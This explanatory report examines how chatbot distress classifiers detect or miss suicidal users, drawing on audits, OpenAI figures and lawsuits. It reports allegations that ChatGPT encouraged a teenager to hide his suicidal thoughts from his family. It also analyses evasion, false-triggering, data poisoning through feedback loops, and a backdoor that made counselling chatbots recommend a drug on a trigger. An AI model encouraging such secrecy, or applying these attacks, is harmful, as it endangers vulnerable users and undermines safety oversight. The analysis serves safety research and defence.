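ChatGPT refused most of the dangerous requests. It generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food, even though one character kept giving innocent reasons for a request ChatGPT had refused. It did better than in the 2025 tests, although the testers followed their own scripts and didn't search systematically for a way past the safeguards.

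One tester described signs of psychosis and then said it was a joke. ChatGPT deleted the disclosure from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. Such deletions could weaken any distress classifier that relies on a chatbot's memory, but the test can't show whether OpenAI's classifier relies on it.

According to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*, OpenAI says its combined data show that it displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be true, because OpenAI's claim covers all its teenage users, while Common Sense Media used a fixed set of prompts spread over many conditions. For example, if teenagers ask about substance use far more often than about mania, the total could rise even as several of the rates in the table fall.

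The comparison with the earlier version has other limits. The testers ran the two rounds one after the other, so OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. They also didn't calculate how often their raters agreed.

### Accounts registered to adults, and Adam's Law

Teenagers who register as adults get these protections only if OpenAI works out that they are under 18. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts, including statements that the user was 13, from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age but never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI says it requires further checks before it decides a user's age, and that it applies some protections in the meantime. A parent might see age-appropriate answers and assume that the alerts are on.

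Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, covers age checks, crisis referrals and parental alerts and takes effect in July 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the law and so had a stake in the results, says ChatGPT failed tests related to all three requirements. These failures don't violate the law because it isn't yet in force. OpenAI also endorsed the law.

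### What simulated users can and cannot show

None of these test programmes attacked a distress classifier directly. A direct test would keep the classifier fixed, change a message in a way designed to fool it, and compare the scores for the original and altered messages. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT, because the app doesn't show them a score. They could do it with a guard model they run themselves, but the result might not apply to the classifier in a commercial product.

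The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited six categories of online harm by testing the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both inside and outside their consumer products. It treated the difference in results as the safety that the product adds. In 145 of the audit's 420 attacks, or 35%, the attackers got the harmful content in full. The audit wasn't designed to test distress detection, but the same method could show whether a product protects distressed users better than its model does alone. It would not separate the effect of classifiers from the effects of instructions and other safeguards.

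Simulated users are most useful for finding failures. One clear disclosure that fails to trigger an alert shows that a failure is possible, and researchers can find it without anyone being in danger. They can also repeat a conversation exactly, then change one feature at a time, such as the age of the account.

Tests with simulated users can't show how often a distress classifier fails in practice, because testers choose how many risky and harmless messages to send. Common Sense Media considered just over half of its mental health prompts serious enough for a crisis resource. That is far more than the 0.15% of weekly users in OpenAI's estimate, so a classifier could have excellent precision on those prompts and still produce mostly false alarms in use.

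The messages may also be unrealistic. Testers have good reason to write explicit disclosures, so that missing one is clearly an error, but many people at risk write indirectly. Stamatis and colleagues point out that using a language model to play the user doesn't solve this, because simulated users tend to be too agreeable. In a separate audit of real conversations, they found a user who had invented a private code for self-harm, which a tester would be unlikely to think of.

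## Distress detection with real users

Real conversations contain indirect and ambiguous messages that testers seldom write, but someone has to decide afterwards which users were at risk, usually from the text alone. Most of the evidence comes from companies that run chatbots, and some comes from people suing those companies.

### How the Ash audit worked

Besides repeating the benchmark tests, Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot. Ash has two safeguards that work separately. Slingshot AI trained the chatbot to respond to suicidal thoughts and self-harm by giving crisis resources, such as the 988 helpline in the United States. A distress classifier also checks the user's messages, without access to the chatbot's answers or internal state.

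The classifier has two stages. The first, which its developers tuned for high recall, flags any message that might be relevant. It works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The second stage, a slower language model, checks the flagged messages and is meant to have high precision. If it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's answers more closely for up to five turns. Slingshot AI trained the embedding-based safeguard on real user data, so it doesn't rely on developers' guesses about how users express distress.

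The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to this use of their data. A language model judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team had refined the judge's instructions by comparing its verdicts with those of clinical psychologists. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists read it, and a third settled any disagreement. The first two agreed on 97% of the cases.

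| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's positive verdicts needed, out of four | 1 | 3 | |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Not detected, so read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Judged not risky | 231 | 33 | 264 |
| Confirmed as risky | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources anyway | 42 | 35 | 77 |
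| User received no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

### The system's misses and the classifier's misses

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%. They divided the three users who received no crisis resources by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. This rate is for the chatbot and classifier together. The 800 conversations include 264 that the psychologists considered harmless, and without those the rate is 3 out of 536, or 0.56%.

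The classifier alone detected 456 of the judge-flagged conversations and missed 80 that psychologists confirmed as risky. Its miss rate was about 15% (80 of 536), roughly 40 times the published rate for the whole system.

The 15% miss rate is a minimum for this group because the psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations that the classifier flagged. If they had rejected a tenth of those, the rate would rise to about 16%. The rate for all risky conversations could be higher or lower, because the count leaves out conversations that both the judge and the classifier missed, and any that only the classifier flagged.

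The chatbot made up for nearly all of the classifier's misses, which is good evidence for having two safeguards that work differently. But only the classifier can trigger Ash's banner and the closer monitoring, so neither would have followed in the 77 conversations where the chatbot gave a helpline number by itself. In a product that alerts parents, the same kind of miss could mean that no alert goes out even though the chatbot replied well.

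The result also depends on the chatbot. Ash was more cautious than the general-purpose models in the benchmark tests, so a general-purpose chatbot with the same classifier might leave more of the 80 users without crisis resources.

The study doesn't show which stage of the classifier caused the misses. Lowering the first stage's threshold might help if that stage failed to flag the messages, but if the second stage rejected them, the change would only send it more messages to reject.

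### Three users without a helpline number

All three failures involved self-harm, not suicide. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message that the psychologists thought could refer to self-harm. In another, Ash encouraged the user to contact someone and the user committed to doing so, but Ash named no helpline. The third user talked through an urge to self-harm, said afterwards that it had passed, and left a grateful comment. That user had received crisis resources a week before the conversation and got another reminder three days after it.

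Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair for at least the last two. Helpline numbers are easy to count, but their presence is a crude measure of whether the user got a good response. The same objection applies to the 77 successes, because the audit shows that the chatbot gave those users crisis resources but doesn't show whether the resources came promptly or helped.

The user who had invented a private code for self-harm later sent messages containing only the code, and the classifier missed these too. The chatbot recognised their meaning and gave crisis resources, because the user had discussed the code with it earlier. This suggests that a distress classifier needs access to earlier messages, at least when users rely on terms they have already explained.

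### What the audit leaves out

The clinical team didn't review the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If both the judge and the classifier missed a risk in one in a thousand of them, there would be about 19 more misses. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their failure rate a lower bound.

The flagging rule also changed between the two batches, from at least one positive verdict out of four in September to at least three in December. The stricter rule saved the psychologists time, since they rejected 49% of the conversations they read, down from 84%. It may also have removed the most ambiguous risky conversations, so the absence of complete failures in December is weak evidence that the system had improved. Among the judge-flagged risky conversations, the classifier's minimum miss rate was higher in December, at 18% compared with 13%, although a difference of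 that size could be chance.

The audit did not measure false alarms, so it can't establish the classifier's precision. It also didn't cover mania, delusions or violence towards others. Everyone in the sample had chosen a mental health app and agreed to share data, so they may describe their feelings more openly than someone who mentions them while asking ChatGPT for homework help.

Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, which gives them an interest in a low failure rate. They did publish the numbers needed to calculate the classifier's failure rate, which is much higher. An independent team could make the audit more convincing by having clinicians read a random sample of all the conversations, including those that both the classifier and the judge passed.

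### How common OpenAI thinks distress is

The 0.15% estimate used in the base-rate example was one of several that OpenAI published in October 2025.

| Sign of risk | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of risk.

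These estimates come from a detection system, so they include its errors. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall, but it published neither the false positive rate nor the recall. It also didn't say whether it had corrected the estimates for false positives and missed cases. If the 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the system's false positive rate must be below about 0.15%, far lower than the 1% in the earlier base-rate example. If OpenAI corrected the number, the system could flag many more people than that.

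Either way, the 0.15% figure leaves out users who hide their suicidal thoughts completely, because they show no explicit sign, so it can't be read as the share of ChatGPT users who are suicidal.

OpenAI also reported that experts who compared 630 answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The experts assessed the chatbot's answers, not the distress classifier.

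### Scores that were too low

Two months earlier, OpenAI had admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have blocked, usually because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". OpenAI said it was adjusting the thresholds.

This admission is only indirect evidence about distress classifiers because it concerns blocking content. The same post describes classifiers that identify answers going against the chatbot's safety training, so the underestimated scores may have been for ChatGPT's answers, not for signs of distress in users.

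Lower thresholds would fix some of these errors, but not those in which the classifier scores a serious case near zero.

OpenAI also acknowledged that parts of ChatGPT's own safety training could degrade in long conversations. The chatbot might point to a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules, a failure that short scripted tests would miss.

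### Carrying context between conversations

A worrying message in one conversation can change the meaning of an ordinary question in a later one. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a way to preserve that context. A specially trained model writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

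These notes are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, so a safety summary could in principle preserve a disclosure that the memory feature had dropped, such as the one from the tester in the previous section, which ChatGPT deleted after it was called a joke. OpenAI hasn't explained whether its distress classifiers or the reviewers who approve parental alerts can see the summaries.

OpenAI tested the updates on invented conversations in which risk became clear over time. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model.

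These improvements are hard to judge without the starting rates, which OpenAI left out. A rise from 40% to 60% and a rise from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first still leaves four unsafe responses in ten. The tests measured ChatGPT's responses, so they don't show how often it failed to create a summary when one was needed.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations. If the model mistakes a line from a user's novel for a confession, the user may get cautious answers to unrelated questions until the summary expires. OpenAI found that answers in everyday chats stayed about as good, but an average over everyday chats would barely reflect the few users with a wrong summary.

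### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Lawsuits can supply a long record of one person's conversations, which aggregate figures lack. Because people sue after terrible outcomes and each side's lawyers choose what to present, these records are best read as case reports and can't show how often a classifier fails.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, on the day the company published its admission about classifiers. The *First Amended Complaint*, from the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in his conversations. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI never stopped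 a conversation.

They also allege that the last image he uploaded, on the day of his death, scored 0% for self-harm risk despite months of related conversations.

If these allegations are true, there were two different failures. The system detected risk in the text many times, so the problem was what OpenAI did with the scores. The classifier itself failed on the image, apparently because it didn't take the earlier conversations into account. Lower thresholds wouldn't have flagged an image that scored zero, but a safety summary might have supplied the missing context.

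The threshold also determines how many of the text messages a system reacts to. More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, and only 23 scored above 90%. Still, 23 such scores on one teenager's account would have been a strong signal if anyone had counted them.

It is unclear when these scores were produced. The family's lawyers present them as OpenAI's real-time records, but attribute the image's score to the Moderation API, which outside developers can also use. Someone could have obtained some of the scores later by running the saved conversations through it. OpenAI's internal logs would show when the scores were produced.

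Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's claim that the service detects self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". That number means little without knowing how it was tested. If 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as OpenAI estimates, a classifier that never flagged anything would classify 99.95% of messages correctly.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on November 25, 2025, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. They also said he had told the chatbot about risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that predated his use of it by several years.

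OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports OpenAI's claim that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Insurance Journal (2025).

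Both accounts imply that ChatGPT or its classifiers detected the risk many times. The parties disagree about whether the response was adequate and who was responsible for what followed.

Disguise could have defeated the classifier on some messages even if the system flagged hundreds of others, so the total number of flags or referrals doesn't show whether it did. To find out, an expert would need the classifier's scores for the messages that OpenAI considers disguised and for similar messages that stated the intention openly.

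### Where the case stands

On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One San Francisco court now handles the pretrial work for all of them. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Raines' allegations are true.

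*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight states announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026.

A complaint that a Lebanese family filed that month concerns alerts more directly. The parents of Mathias Habib, 15, allege that on March 30, 2026, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that OpenAI alerted neither them nor the authorities. He died 23 days later, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). These allegations are also untested. As with the missing alerts in Common Sense Media's tests, the classifier or a reviewer could be responsible, or the account may not have been linked to a parent's.

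The widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT either failed to connect the warning signs or was never properly designed to recognise the threat, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Her case involves a different kind of risk but raises the same uncertainty. Pretrial disclosure of classifier scores and reviewers' decisions could help distinguish these explanations in all three cases.

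### People who hide their distress

Some people will deliberately hide distress from a chatbot, and how common this is matters a great deal for a classifier that reads only text. It is hard to tell from a conversation whether someone is doing this. Neither Ash user who wrote in shorthand was clearly hiding anything. One had discussed the private code with the chatbot, and the other used an abbreviation that the psychologists could interpret. The motive is also unclear when people use slang from self-harm or eating-disorder communities, because they may be avoiding moderators or just writing the way others around them do.

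Some users may hide distress because they fear what a flag will lead to, such as an alert to a parent or a referral to the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Stamatis and colleagues note that false alarms in clinical care can lead to unnecessary hospitalisation, emotional harm and financial costs. They consider these risks much smaller with AI, but a user who fears them has a reason to stay silent even when an alarm would be correct.

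Users who hide distress from their family may still tell a chatbot about it. Lawyers for Adam Raine's family allege that he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts he kept from his family, and that ChatGPT encouraged him to keep them secret. If so, he was hiding his distress mainly from the people an alert would have reached. Such a user may stop confiding in a chatbot once an alert seems likely.

In the 2003 study, most patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts. That result can't be used to estimate how often chatbot users hide such thoughts, because the patients were talking to people and the study looked only at those who later died. Someone might be more honest with a chatbot because it seems unable to judge them, or less honest if it can contact a parent.

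Researchers could better estimate how often users hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot by asking consenting users about such thoughts in a confidential questionnaire and comparing their answers with what they wrote to the chatbot. Some would hide their thoughts in both places, so the result would still be an underestimate. Follow-up questions could help separate users who hid their distress from those who just never brought it up.

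The effect of rerouting on disclosure is also uncertain. OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that it moves sensitive conversations to safer models. Some users called this patronising, but we can't tell from complaints how many people dislike it or whether they become less open afterwards. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. That test covered ordinary conversations, so it provides little evidence about people who were in distress when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

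Stamatis and colleagues call for research into how safety interventions affect people's use of a chatbot and their willingness to seek help. A company could randomly vary the wording or timing of an intervention in lower-risk cases, then follow up with users outside the chat. Counting later flags would not be enough, because the count would fall whether users felt better or had learned to avoid messages that trigger a flag.

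## Whether the attacks carry over to distress classifiers

No published experiment appears to have poisoned a distress classifier, and the tests of forced false alarms used abuse classifiers or chatbots' refusals. The closest experiment, in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026), poisoned counselling chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned two open language models on counselling dialogues, a few of them poisoned so that a trigger would make the chatbot recommend a specific antidepressant by name. Both models learned this reliably with less than 0.6% of the dialogue turns poisoned. They rarely did it without the trigger, and the quality of their other answers didn't noticeably fall.

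Counselling data is therefore no harder to poison than other text, at least for an attacker who can insert whole dialogues. But someone attacking a distress classifier would usually supply only a user's messages, and someone else would label them. Reviews of medical AI don't cover this case. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists attack success rates of 60–80% for language models used in clinical documentation and diagnosis, but those figures come from laboratory tests on standard language datasets.

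The rest has to be inferred. In the table, "shown" means someone has demonstrated the step in an experiment or a real system, "likely" means it follows from something shown, and "unknown" means there is too little evidence to say.

| Step | Evasion | False-triggering | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack works on abuse classifiers | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| It would work on a distress classifier | Likely | Likely | Likely |
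| People have a reason to try it | Likely | Shown, but with a reporting tool | Unknown |
| Someone has done it to a chatbot's distress classifier | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Evasion and the wish to stay unnoticed

Distress classifiers use the same kinds of language model as abuse classifiers, so altered wording should fool them too. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 altered forms of words that people had written online. Attacks using these forms succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, a similar model.

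A user who wants to hide distress may not need to alter any words. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight widely used language models struggled to detect suicidal thoughts in 1,308 test cases that only implied them. Nobody designed those cases to defeat a particular model, so anyone who deliberately wrote in the same indirect way would benefit from the same weakness without sending any test queries.

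Evasion of distress classifiers differs from evasion of other safety classifiers more in motive than in mechanism. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Asked why they had turned to AI, 62% said they didn't want to burden or worry another person, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after a husband with Alzheimer's. An alert to a relative would cause the worry that the first group wanted to avoid, and a referral to the authorities would bring about what the second group feared.

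The participants also ranked six possible responses to an explicit statement of suicidal thoughts. Varadarajan and colleagues turned the rankings into a score, which is positive if someone prefers crisis resources or a handoff to a person over further conversation. The score averaged 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year and 0.54 among those with any. Among those with two or more signs of high risk, it averaged 0.07, which is almost no preference either way.

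Some users therefore probably have a reason to avoid a distress classifier. The survey had no question about whether anyone had done so, and it left out people who stay away from chatbots altogether. OpenAI's claim that Adam Raine disguised his intentions remains untested.

### Does hardening help or drive people into silence?

Hardening a classifier means training it to recognise disguised or indirect messages. There is some evidence that this works for detecting abuse. After Le and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on the human-written variants, it recognised toxic comments containing them better than Perspective did.

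Most of the benefit of hardening a distress classifier would probably go to people who write indirectly but aren't hiding anything. A hardened classifier could help the chatbot recognize their distress and offer help they would have accepted, which is a good reason to build one.

The argument against hardening is that users adapt to the consequences of being flagged. If indirect remarks start to trigger alerts, some people will stop making them, and then the classifier can't detect their distress and the chatbot can't respond to it. Suppose 1,000 at-risk users talk to a chatbot and its classifier detects 700 of them. Hardening raises that to 800. If one in eight of those 800 learns to say nothing, detections fall back to 700, and the 100 who went silent also lose the chatbot's reply.

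Nobody has measured that share for a real product. It probably depends more on what happens after a flag than on the classifier's accuracy, because few people would censor themselves to avoid seeing a helpline number. The case for hardening the classifier is therefore strong when a flag only shows a helpline banner, but much weaker when it can alert a parent or the police. A company that wants both responses could harden the classifier for the banner and require clearer evidence before alerting anyone.

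### False alarms about someone else

Zhang and colleagues needed an automated search to find short texts that trigger a guard model, but falsely triggering a distress classifier would probably take no skill. A prankster could type something alarming on a friend's unlocked phone. Flagging the message would be correct given its text. The mistake would be assuming the friend wrote it, and a more accurate reading of the text wouldn't prevent that.

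Shared accounts cause the same confusion without any malice. If two siblings use one login, a worrying message from one could lead to an alert about the other. Pasted text can also cause it, since the user may be a student analysing a novel or someone who wants advice about a friend's message. An attacker could also plant distressing text in a document that someone else will upload. It is unknown whether this would work on a current chatbot, and it depends on whether the distress classifier scores files or only what the user types.

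All these attacks require some access to the victim's account or documents, which limits how far they could spread. A tool that lets strangers report someone removes that limit.

### Reddit's crisis message

On March 4, 2020, Reddit announced a tool that let users flag someone who seemed to be struggling. According to Engadget's *Reddit lets users support one another with Crisis Text Line partnership* (2020), the flagged person would get a private message about how to text a trained crisis counsellor. Reddit also offered the service to the person who made the report, since reporting someone can be upsetting.

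Some users began to send the message as a taunt. Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, describes reports of its abuse in online arguments and discussion of the practice among K-pop and basketball fans. In March 2022, a moderator of a wrestling forum told users they could report false flags through a link in the message or block the account that sends it. In May 2024, users noticed many more of these messages and speculated that a bot was sending them.

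This is weak evidence of how widespread the misuse was, because Know Your Meme relies largely on users' own posts, the claim about a bot is a guess, and Reddit doesn't appear to have published figures. But it does show that people will use an offer of help as an insult when doing so takes only a few taps. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* still lists the reporting route and says that Reddit contacts the person confidentially after a report. Unlike its Snapchat entry, its Reddit entry doesn't mention a review by the company before anyone connects the user with support.

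The Reddit abuse exploited a reporting tool. A person decided that the message should go out, so no classifier had to misjudge any text. The case is evidence of a motive for false-triggering, but not of how easily someone could fool a distress classifier.

It also suggests a harm that a count of false alarms would miss. Anyone who blocked the account to stop the taunts would also miss messages sent through it by people who were sincerely worried. A chatbot user who has seen several false crisis banners might likewise ignore a correct one, so false alarms can lead to missed help later even if the classifier never changes.

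### What persistent notes would add

The effects of a false alarm normally end with the conversation or the alert. Safety summaries, the notes on earlier signs of risk that OpenAI introduced in May 2026, could make them last longer. A prank might affect how ChatGPT answers an unrelated question days later, and the account's owner might not know why. Two pranks a few days apart could also look like a developing crisis.

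The notes last a limited time and have a narrow use, which should reduce the damage from a false one. Mental health experts advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it. It is unknown whether anyone can plant a false note.

Notes could also prevent false alarms. A note that a user was writing a novel, or that a brother sometimes used the account, would help ChatGPT interpret the next alarming message. It would also help if each note recorded whether the words were typed, pasted or taken from a file.

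Letting users read and correct their notes has a serious drawback as a safeguard when the notes concern distress. A controlling partner or parent with access to the account could read them too, and find something the user had told only the chatbot. A simple way to dispute a warning without displaying the history behind it might be safer.

### Four ways back into the training data

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites a survey of 28 organisations that feared data poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. It is less clear who would want to poison a distress classifier. A group that resents crisis banners might try to get its slang labelled harmless, and a vandal might want to make the product unbearable, but there is no record of either.

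What such an attacker could do depends on the feedback loop, the route by which conversations return as training data.

| Feedback loop | Attacker controls inputs? | Attacker controls labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians review messages | Yes | No |
| A language model labels messages | Yes | Sometimes, if the text can sway the model |
| Users rate flags or responses | Yes | Yes, for their own conversations |
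| A model multiplies rare examples | Yes, for the originals | No, the copies take the original's label |

All four rows apply only if the company trains on users' conversations. Chatbot companies publish little about this, so outsiders mostly don't know which loops they use for distress.

Clinician review is the hardest feedback loop to poison. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, report that an attacker who can change only the text may need up to ten times as much poisoned data as one who can also change labels. But text-only poisoning survives relabelling better. Any number of clinicians would label a convincing fake disclosure "at risk", because that is the right label for the text.

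Clinicians also have limited time. Stamatis and colleagues tightened the rule for sending Ash conversations to psychologists because the first rule produced more false positives than the team could keep reviewing. Nobody was attacking that audit, but an attacker who flooded a review queue could force a company to tighten its rule too, and the ambiguous cases would probably be the first to go unread.

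A model that labels messages repeats its mistakes, so if an attacker finds a kind of text that it mislabels, every message of that kind enters the training data with the wrong label. The text might also contain instructions that influence the model directly. Huang and colleagues showed that such instructions work on a model that generates training examples for an abuse classifier, so they are likely to work on some labelling models too.

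Users' ratings give an attacker the most control. For *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues held workshops on toxicity detectors with 18 people, including content moderators. Some moderators wanted their communities to be able to correct a detector's mistakes, but warned that "bad actors" could feed it false corrections. These are informed opinions, not measurements. Warner and colleagues also cite real cases of false reporting, in which activists got porn performers' Instagram accounts closed and political groups got rivals' Facebook content removed.

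Honest ratings may be a bigger problem for distress classifiers. A user may dismiss a crisis banner because it was wrong, or because it was right but unwelcome. If the people most at risk are also the least keen on a handoff, as the survey suggests, their negative ratings could train the classifier to miss them. This is likely even without an attacker wherever a company treats a dismissal as a "harmless" label.

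Warner and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from false corrections by giving each person or community a separate model. That could work for toxicity classifiers, since norms differ between groups. But a personal distress classifier would be dangerous, because someone who kept dismissing its warnings would train it to stop issuing them.

**Synthetic multiplication**, which generates many training examples from each original, is tempting for distress classifiers because real examples are rare and private. An attacker who got a few originals accepted would gain extra influence through the generated copies without any access to the labels, as with the jailbreaks in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

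### Five fakes among 500

OpenAI estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a million messages would contain about 500 positive examples. If an attacker got five fake disclosures accepted as positives, they would make up about 1% of the positive examples but only 0.0005% of all the messages.

How the company handles the data can raise or lower that share. The figures below are invented, except for the 500 and, in the last row, the 22. Qiu and colleagues' Chinese dataset had 22 labels for preparation for a suicide attempt.

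| What the company does | Genuine positives left | Fakes left | Fakes as a share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Takes a random tenth of all messages | 50 | 0.5 on average | 1.0% |
| Takes the 100 highest-scoring positives, including every fake | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Removes near-copies, and the fakes are alike | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Removes near-copies, but the fakes differ and 100 genuine messages are alike | 401 | 5 | 1.2% |
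| Has clinicians reject three fakes and, by mistake, 50 genuine messages | 450 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Multiplies one rare category, and every fake is in it | 22 | 5 | 18.5% |

Random sampling doesn't change the expected share of fakes, but it makes the attack less reliable, since there is a 59% chance that none of the five fakes is selected. Choosing the highest-scoring messages makes the attack more reliable, because an attacker can write fakes to be noticed, while many people in distress don't write that way. Deduplication stops an attacker who reuses the same text. It can backfire against one who varies the wording, because distressed people often use the same few phrases and the filter may delete their real messages.

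Review helps most when the fake is obviously harmless text with the wrong label. It helps much less when the fake is a plausible disclosure, because the reader sees only the text. All distress labels are uncertain for the same reason. The last row is the most worrying, and a company could end up in that situation by trying to improve detection of its most urgent cases.

Rarity also affects which errors are easy to cause. An attacker's fake examples labelled "harmless" would be outnumbered by 999,500 genuine ones. But if the company trained on equal numbers of positive and harmless messages, five fakes would make up about 0.5% of the set, roughly a thousand times their original share. Huang and colleagues' Omission Attack caused misses through the unsafe examples alone, so a large harmless class doesn't guarantee protection against misses.

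The 1% share here is only five examples. In *Rapid Poison*, 1% was enough to make a classifier flag almost every question about law, but the full training set had 6,000 examples, so about 60 were poisoned. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* warns against comparing percentages across datasets of different sizes, because the same percentage can succeed or fail depending on the size. Experiments on backdoors in language models found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage, and none suggests that five would be enough. It is not known how many it would take to poison a distress classifier. If it took 60, an attacker would have to slip them in among 500 genuine positives, where they would make up more than a tenth of the total and be much easier to spot.

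### Which defences carry over

Random audits of unflagged conversations help against all three attacks because an attacker can't choose which conversations the auditors read. A random sample would also make a fairly clean test set. If five in a million messages were fake, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing any of them.

A newer version of the Ash audit includes such a check. Clinicians who couldn't see the automated verdicts read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. Six showed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. From this, Stamatis and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that failures make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations.

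That limit offers little reassurance because only 1% of the sampled conversations showed any risk. A failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half of the at-risk conversations went without crisis resources. Six successes out of six can't rule that out with much confidence, because the 95% interval for the miss rate runs up to about 46%. The result also covers only the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the classifier flagged any of the six.

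A general-purpose chatbot would need a far larger audit, because 600 random ChatGPT users would include only about one with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Even a huge audit would miss people who hid their distress completely, because the clinicians would read the same harmless text that the classifier was given.

Provenance records carry over well as a defence against poisoning, but hardly at all as a defence against the other attacks. They raise a privacy problem for distress classifiers, because a record that links a suicidal disclosure to a named account is sensitive in a way that a record of a jailbreak isn't. Replacing account names with random codes, and deleting the link between codes and accounts after a fixed period, would reduce this problem and keep most of the benefit.

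Reading whole conversations should help with indirect messages, private shorthand and pasted fiction. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) used 662 conversations to test a system that tracks risk over several turns. Of these, 286 involved self-harm and 213 involved harm to others. The paper reports recall of 91% for self-harm and 92% for harm to others, with false positive rates of 0% and 7%. The system and the human annotators first flagged risk about two turns apart on average, though the median gap was zero.

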